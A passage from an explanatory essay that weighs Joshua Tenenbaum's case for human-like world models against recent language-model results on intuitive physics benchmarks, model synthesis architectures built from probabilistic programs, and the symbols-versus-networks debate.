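He explains the jaggedness with a distinction he credits to work with Fedorenko, the psycholinguist Roger Levy and their labs. Formal linguistic competence is implicit knowledge of the rules of a language, which lets someone produce and understand sentences. Functional linguistic competence means combining language with other abilities, such as logic, causal reasoning or understanding people. Someone with a lot of formal competence but little functional competence can write a grammatically flawless sentence about a tower of blocks that couldn't stand.

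The evidence for formal competence is strong. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can predict how the brain's language regions respond to sentences and where a surprising twist will slow readers down. Tenenbaum writes that such models fall far short on functional competence. That is surely right for a model like GPT-2, but the claim is much harder to make about models that can now carry out long chains of mathematical reasoning.

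### Block towers and dominoes

The essay's main experimental evidence against current models comes from *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2025). Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues gave five models that accept images the kinds of tasks psychologists use to study common sense. One task used 100 photographs of real wooden towers, each two to four blocks high. Almost all the models could name the background colour, but only GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did better than chance at judging whether a tower was stable. Both margins were small, and Claude's could have been luck.

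People weren't very good at this either, averaging 65.6% correct. So Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also checked whether the models gave the same answers as people, right or wrong. Only GPT-4V's answers bore any relation to people's, and they explained about 7% of the variation in them. The average of everyone's answers explained about 35%. No model matched people in any of the three areas tested: intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology. But GPT-4V came close to human accuracy on one causal task, which asked how many blocks would fall if one were removed.

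Tenenbaum calls these models state of the art in his essay, but they date from 2023 and 2024. For DominoBench, published in November 2026, Ferrara tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and three versions of Gemini 4. Each drawing in the benchmark shows a chain reaction of balls, ramps, seesaws and dominoes, with people standing in the way. The drawings come in pairs that differ in one measurement, such as the width of a counterweight, and that difference determines whether a particular person survives.

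Without help, the best models were right about that person 75% of the time. Giving the same answer to both drawings would score 50%. They got everyone's fate right in both drawings for at most 40% of the pairs. Four Claude models often gave identical answers to both drawings. They were also overconfident, like the system in Tenenbaum's CAPTCHA demonstration. When their confidence about the person's fate was at least 80%, they were right only 59% to 63% of the time.

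Ferrara then gave the models hints. Pointing to the step that mattered usually helped only a little. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates also helped only a little for the three Claude models tested this way. Writing out the calculation for the models, with speeds that a still picture can't show, raised the leading models' scores to between 80% and 92%. Most of them could use the right number when they had it but didn't work it out themselves. That seems to support Tenenbaum, because the purpose of a world model is to work out what will happen.

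But Ferrara didn't test people on these drawings, and they might struggle too. If people see positions only roughly, as Battaglia and colleagues' model assumes, they could easily miss a slightly wider counterweight. DominoBench shows that the models are poor at precise prediction, but not that they are worse at it than people.

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested generalization more directly in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* They trained versions of a small open model on pictures of block towers, some by trial and error, with rewards for stable towers, and others from correct answers. Either way, a version trained to slide a tower's top block into the centre scored almost exactly the maximum of 20. When it had to slide a block on the floor into line with the tower, which is nearly the same problem, its score fell below zero.

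This is the weakness Tenenbaum describes, and letting the model learn by acting didn't fix it. But the model has only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and was trained on a single task. The network still contained part of what a world model needs, because Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could determine a tower's stability from its internal activity, even though the model couldn't reliably use that information in new tasks.

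### Capable, or like us?

Tenenbaum's essay says that scaled-up models generalize "only weakly and unpredictably" outside their training data. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude got ahead near the end, but Claude's training data could not have included a proof because none existed.

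A defender of Tenenbaum could reply that each step probably resembled mathematics in the training data. But the steps in most human proofs also resemble mathematics that the mathematician had already seen, so similarity this loose doesn't distinguish machines from people. The claim would be easier to test if someone said in advance how to measure similarity and which tasks should be too different from the training data for a language model to manage.

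Language models are also being used for tasks well beyond text and photo captioning. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

The criticism that language models are jagged has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two models with about the same benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot on ordinary professional work. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking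 out the key findings. These tasks require professional skill, so the results don't show that models fail at what a child can do.

Some of the jaggedness could come from differences in what companies are able to train for, and not only from world models. A computer can check a proof, so it is easy to reward a model for a correct one, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a report makes the important point.

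Tenenbaum's early examples didn't separate the question of whether a system is capable from the question of whether it works as people do. He took the caption bot's mistakes as a sign that it wasn't thinking as we do. By the September 2025 abstract from MIT CSAIL, he was separating the two questions. He granted that language models' responses are often very like a reasonable person's, but wrote that the processes behind them don't, "at least obviously", have much in common with the human mind.

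Making a machine more capable won't settle whether it is like us. People misjudge about a third of the towers, so a machine that judged every tower correctly would be more capable than us and less like us. Jaggedness is also mostly a matter of how much a machine is like us. Tenenbaum calls a task easy when people find it easy, and different tasks should be hard for a machine that works differently.

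His argument about data also still holds after the results of 2026. At the 2024 symposium, his colleague Laura Schulz compared the data used to train GPT-4 with what a child receives, and said the difference was like that between the population of Tokyo and the number of people in the room. Proving a famous theorem doesn't narrow that gap. How much the gap matters depends on the question from 2022 of whether a network's training should count as childhood alone or as evolution too.

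Tenenbaum now concedes much more than he did in 2018, when he said there was no real AI. In the essay, he calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars", and he uses language models as translators in his own work. His objection has shifted from what the machines can't do to how unevenly they do it, how much data they need, and how little we learn about ourselves from them. His view of the human mind has hardly changed. He still wants a machine that learns like a child. In March 2018, according to MIT Technology Review, he said such a machine almost certainly couldn't be built within ten years. His view of the mind rests on experiments with children and adults, so losing the caption bot and the CAPTCHA as examples doesn't undermine it.

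## How does he now propose to build human-like AI?

If a person's knowledge takes the form of a program, then learning means writing programs. Tenenbaum told the 2018 class that this was much harder than training a neural network, and that "we don't know how to do anything like that yet".

Backpropagation shows which way to adjust each connection in a neural network to reduce its error. There is no equivalent method for programs. Changing one character in a working program may do nothing or may stop it from running, and neither result helps in choosing the next change. There are also far too many programs to try them all. If each line could be any of 100 instructions, there would be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different ten-line programs.

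### The child as hacker

Developmental psychologists often describe children as scientists who form theories and test them through play. Tenenbaum gave the class a related idea, the child as hacker, in the MIT sense of someone who keeps improving their code. An improvement can make the code more accurate, faster, more elegant, easier to explain or just more entertaining. Programmers adjust the numbers in functions they already have, which is roughly what training a neural network does. They also write new functions, adapt old code to new jobs, reorganize whole libraries and ask other people for their code. Tenenbaum thinks children's learning has a counterpart to each of these.

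His early example was the handwriting system he published with Lake and Salakhutdinov in 2015. Each of its programs builds a character from strokes and smaller pieces of strokes. Given an unfamiliar character, the system finds the most efficient program that could have drawn it. Tenenbaum called this "one small step". The system could combine strokes in new ways, but its designers had chosen strokes as the building blocks, and a real hacker would sometimes need to invent new kinds of building block.

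### Language models as translators

At the 2022 summer school, doctoral student Susanne Haridi asked how models of the mind could account for learning from explanations. Someone told that red balls always fly upwards can use the fact immediately, and a few sentences about falsification can change how they approach every later question. Tenenbaum replied that a specific fact might be like one new line in mental code, while a general principle might be more like a program that writes or changes other programs.

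In August, about three months before ChatGPT came out, his group was trying to translate ordinary language into code of this kind. It was using GPT-3 and Codex, two OpenAI models that write text and computer code. He warned the students not to take the models too literally as accounts of the brain, given how much training they need. But they supplied part of what he had lacked in 2018. A network trained on a lot of code can guess a promising program straight away, so the search doesn't have to start from scratch.

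Lio Wong, Gabriel Grand, Alexander Lew and others developed the idea in *From Word Models to World Models* (2023). They call it rational meaning construction. On this account, the meaning of a sentence is a piece of code in a "probabilistic language of thought", the internal language in which people represent how the world might be. A system built this way works as follows:

1. Someone describes a situation in ordinary words and asks a question about it.
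2. A language model translates each sentence into code. A statement becomes a condition that the imagined world has to meet, and a question becomes a query.
3. A probabilistic program generates possible worlds, and Bayesian inference favours the ones that meet the conditions.
4. The system works out the answer from those worlds.

Sentences can be ambiguous, so the language model produces a range of likely translations. Tenenbaum argues in his 2026 essay that a much smaller model than today's leading ones would be enough, because it doesn't have to do the reasoning.

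The group's first test used the red and yellow blocks from the 2013 picture study. Cedegao Zhang, Wong, Grand and Tenenbaum replaced the pictures with written descriptions. Some were vague, such as "a tall stack of red blocks", and others gave exact numbers and positions for several stacks. A language model turned each description into code for a simulation. In a made-up example, "tall" might become a random height between six and ten blocks, so that each run builds a slightly different stack. The researchers averaged the results from a few translations, each simulated a few times. According to the essay, which gives no figure, these averages predicted people's judgments almost as well as the original model had with pictures.

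Tenenbaum contrasts this result with Schulze Buschoff's study, in which models that accept images did badly on what he considers much simpler tasks. The comparison is unfair to the image models, because they had to judge real towers from photographs, while Zhang's system received its scenes in words and ran them in a simulator that people had designed. A fairer test would compare Zhang's system with the same language model answering the same written questions by itself. Tenenbaum's group made this kind of comparison in a later project about sport.

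### A new model for every situation

The essay admits that cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code in every area where these models predict people's reasoning well. Nobody writes the code for a child's mind, so a full theory has to explain where that code comes from.

Tyler Brooke-Wilson suggested in his 2023 MIT dissertation that the mind builds a small model for each new situation, includes only what seems relevant, and reasons within it, rather than relying on one giant model of the world. Tenenbaum and his colleagues call this a model synthesis architecture (MSA).

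Suppose $K$ is everything a person knows, $\tau$ is the problem and $A$ is the answer. An ideal reasoner would use all of $K$ to calculate the probability of each answer, but that would take far too long. The MSA uses a small model $M$ instead and relies on the approximation

$$P(A \mid M) \approx P(A \mid \tau, K)$$

This works only if $M$ contains the things that matter. Much of the difficulty therefore moves from reasoning to choosing what to include in $M$.

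Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a prototype. Suppose it learns that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and has to judge how hard Sam tried. It goes through four stages:

1. **Parse the facts.** A language model turns the result into a condition and the question into a query. The code uses names such as `lost` and `effort_level_in_race`, which don't yet have definitions.
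2. **Recall relevant knowledge.** The language model writes down in English what might matter, for example that strength varies from athlete to athlete and that stronger athletes may try harder. It produces eight versions, each with a list of what depends on what, and then scores them to choose the best.
3. **Write a small model.** The language model turns the chosen description into a probabilistic program, which supplies the missing definitions.
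4. **Infer.** A standard inference method runs the program many times and throws away the runs in which Sam and Kay didn't win, as in the touchscreen example. Sam's effort in the remaining runs gives the answer.

### The sleepless rower

To see whether the prototype could cope with the unexpected, Wong and colleagues asked 20 people to act as sports commentators. Each added details that would change their own predictions about a future match. One wrote that Kay hadn't slept enough and could barely stay awake during the race.

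This made-up program shows how such a detail can change a judgment:

```
strong = flip(0.5)
sleepless = flip(0.1)
if sleepless: loses = flip(0.7 if strong else 0.9)
else:         loses = flip(0.2 if strong else 0.8)
observe(sleepless)
observe(loses)
return strong
```

If the program had no variable for sleep and used only the probabilities in the `else` line, a loss would lower the probability that Kay is strong from 50% to 20%. With the missed sleep included, the probability falls only to about 44%, because tiredness could also explain the loss. The prototype can add a variable for sleep in response to the commentator's remark, which a model written in advance without that variable couldn't use.

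Wong and colleagues compared the prototype with people in three experiments:

| Experiment | What people read | People | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match results, with a full explanation of what affects them | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | Match results, with only a brief background | 80 | 18 |
| 3 | Match results, a brief background and a commentator's detail | 20 | 9 |

The stories in the first two experiments were about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, and the third left out biathlon. Each story came with eight questions about the athletes and future matches. People gave five answers to each question and could spread them out to show uncertainty. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, the language model inside the prototype, on the questions without the probabilistic programs. It answered either directly or after reasoning in writing.

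The prototype's average answers generally matched people's about as well as the answers from one random half of the participants matched those from the other half. The language model alone usually matched people's answers less well, and the gap was largest in the third experiment. The model tended to give too much weight to surprising results, so a single unlucky loss could make it rate a successful athlete below someone that athlete usually beat.

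The gap was also wider for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although the two sports work in almost the same way in these stories. Tug-of-war problems had appeared in earlier publications, so the language model might have seen them during training, but the canoe version was new. This fits Tenenbaum's claim that language models do worse away from their training data. The biathlon result fits less well, because the language model alone did about as well as the prototype. Wong and colleagues suggest that the participants, who didn't know the sport, may have been the ones who struggled.

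The third experiment tested only nine of the 81 details the commentators produced. The researchers kept details about a single athlete and left out general ones such as rain. People's answers also varied a lot, which makes it easier for a model to agree with them as well as they agree with one another.

The comparison model, Llama 3.1, was also fairly weak. It dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues didn't test any of the leading reasoning models. They expect those models to do better alone, but also to write better programs inside an MSA, and they don't know which effect would be larger. A later conference abstract, *Modeling Open World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, adds tests of cut-down versions of the system and again reports an advantage over "the base LM alone".

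### Writing programs without learning

The prototype writes programs, but it doesn't yet learn in the way Tenenbaum described in 2018. It often misinterpreted remarks that depended on the order of events, such as a commentator's remark that Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match, which limited Kay's strength from then on. It could handle such remarks once the researchers gave it an example with code for putting events in order. It was good at rearranging pieces from its examples but had trouble inventing new ones, a limit it shared with the handwriting system.

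The prototype also doesn't keep the programs it builds. Wong and colleagues want later versions to learn from their successes and failures, and to add useful concepts to the language they write programs in. The prototype has no good way to tell whether a program is right, either. It accepts the first one that runs and returns an answer, even if that program leaves out something important.

The system is also very different from a machine that starts as a baby. Its knowledge of rowing and sleep comes from a language model that a company made by scaling up. Tenenbaum believes that thinking comes before language in children, but this system can't reason about a canoe race until a language model has supplied the ideas. He writes that a language model isn't the only way to build an MSA. He also sees a resemblance between the language model and the brain's long-term memory, where much knowledge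 is implicit until a task requires it.

He says one of the main open questions is whether the brain really works like this. In 2022 he said his MIT colleague Vikash Mansinghka was working on one way to connect probabilistic programs to the brain, using compilers that turn the programs into networks of simulated spiking neurons. Success would show that a brain could run such programs, but not that human brains do.

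### Weeks of programming in a day

The essay came out in early 2026. In it, Tenenbaum expects that over the next two years, more and more Bayesian models that once took weeks to program will take a day or less, with almost instant testing. He credits language models that can write code, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

Early signs are good. In *auto-psych* (June 2026), AI agents write theories of human behaviour as probabilistic programs. The system starts with a few models, and a "critic" suggests eight ways the best one might differ from the human data. A "theorist" then writes new models to fix any significant differences. The system also chooses which experiment would be most informative and writes the code to run it. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a second system of this kind, AutoCog, and notes that both have so far worked with a single type of experiment.

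These systems automate the step that Tenenbaum expected to get faster. Testing his forecast properly would require timing researchers as they build the same model with and without such tools.

Faster programming won't necessarily produce better theories. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can predict behaviour well while misrepresenting the mental process behind it. That risk probably grows when a machine can try many models in an afternoon, because some will fit the data by chance.

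### Do people think in symbols at all?

Two of Tenenbaum's past collaborators have questioned a more basic assumption. Thomas Griffiths edited a 2024 book on Bayesian models of the mind with him, and Brenden Lake led the work on handwritten characters. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that neural networks now show the abilities that once seemed to require symbols:

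- Compositionality is the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Language models can now combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, such as a mathematical proof in the style of Shakespeare.
- Productivity is the ability to produce and understand things one has never met before. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.
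- Inductive biases are the assumptions that let a learner get a lot from a few examples. Researchers used to build these in as symbols. Now they can train a network on many small learning problems until it gets good at learning new ones, a method called meta-learning.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbols may correctly describe the problem a mind solves, even if the process by which it solves the problem is more like a neural network. This distinction between problem and process comes from the vision scientist David Marr. They also concede that the networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which are themselves symbolic systems. People need perhaps 10 to 100 million words to learn a language, while large models are trained on trillions. Networks trained on only as much data as a child gets don't yet have strong symbolic abilities.

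The evidence from the canoe races has a serious problem. Wong and colleagues present the MSA as a hypothesis about how people reach their answers, but they measured only the answers. A better network than Llama 3.1 might give similar answers without writing any program.

Tenenbaum's essay defends symbols against the older complaint that symbolic systems are huge, slow and written by hand, but it doesn't directly answer Griffiths and colleagues. He replies that symbolic models can be "small, bespoke, and transient", quick to run and disposable, and that the mind can write them itself. This makes symbols much more plausible as part of human thinking, but it doesn't show that people use them.

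The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the MSA, a neural network holds most of the knowledge, and symbols appear only when a problem requires them. Griffiths and colleagues suspect the truth is somewhere between networks that simply implement symbols and networks that do without them.

Experiments could help distinguish the views. If people first write a small model and then reason inside it, someone who never thinks of Kay's tiredness should ignore it in every related answer. A detail that requires a new variable should also slow people down more than one that fits the model they already have. Wong and colleagues suggest reaction times as one way to test theories like theirs.

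### Do coding agents already do this?

A coding agent can read a question about a canoe race, write a simulation, run it and report the result. Like the prototype, its main parts are a language model with broad knowledge, a programming language and a computer to run the code. For someone who only wants good answers, a coding agent may already do much of what Tenenbaum proposes. A coding agent can also fix a program that gives silly results, which the prototype can't.

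One difference is that the prototype's answer always comes from the program, whereas a coding agent can skip the simulation, or run it and ignore the result. Relying on the program keeps the prototype's answers about Kay's strength, effort and next race consistent with one another. But an engineer could remove much of this difference by instructing an agent to answer only from its simulation.

The other difference is that companies want their agents to be right, while Tenenbaum wants a model that reasons as people do, including when they are wrong. Researchers could give a current coding agent the canoe-race stories and compare its answers with the participants'. If the agent matched them as well as the MSA does, the case for a separate architecture would have to depend on its needing a smaller language model, or on evidence about how people reach their answers.
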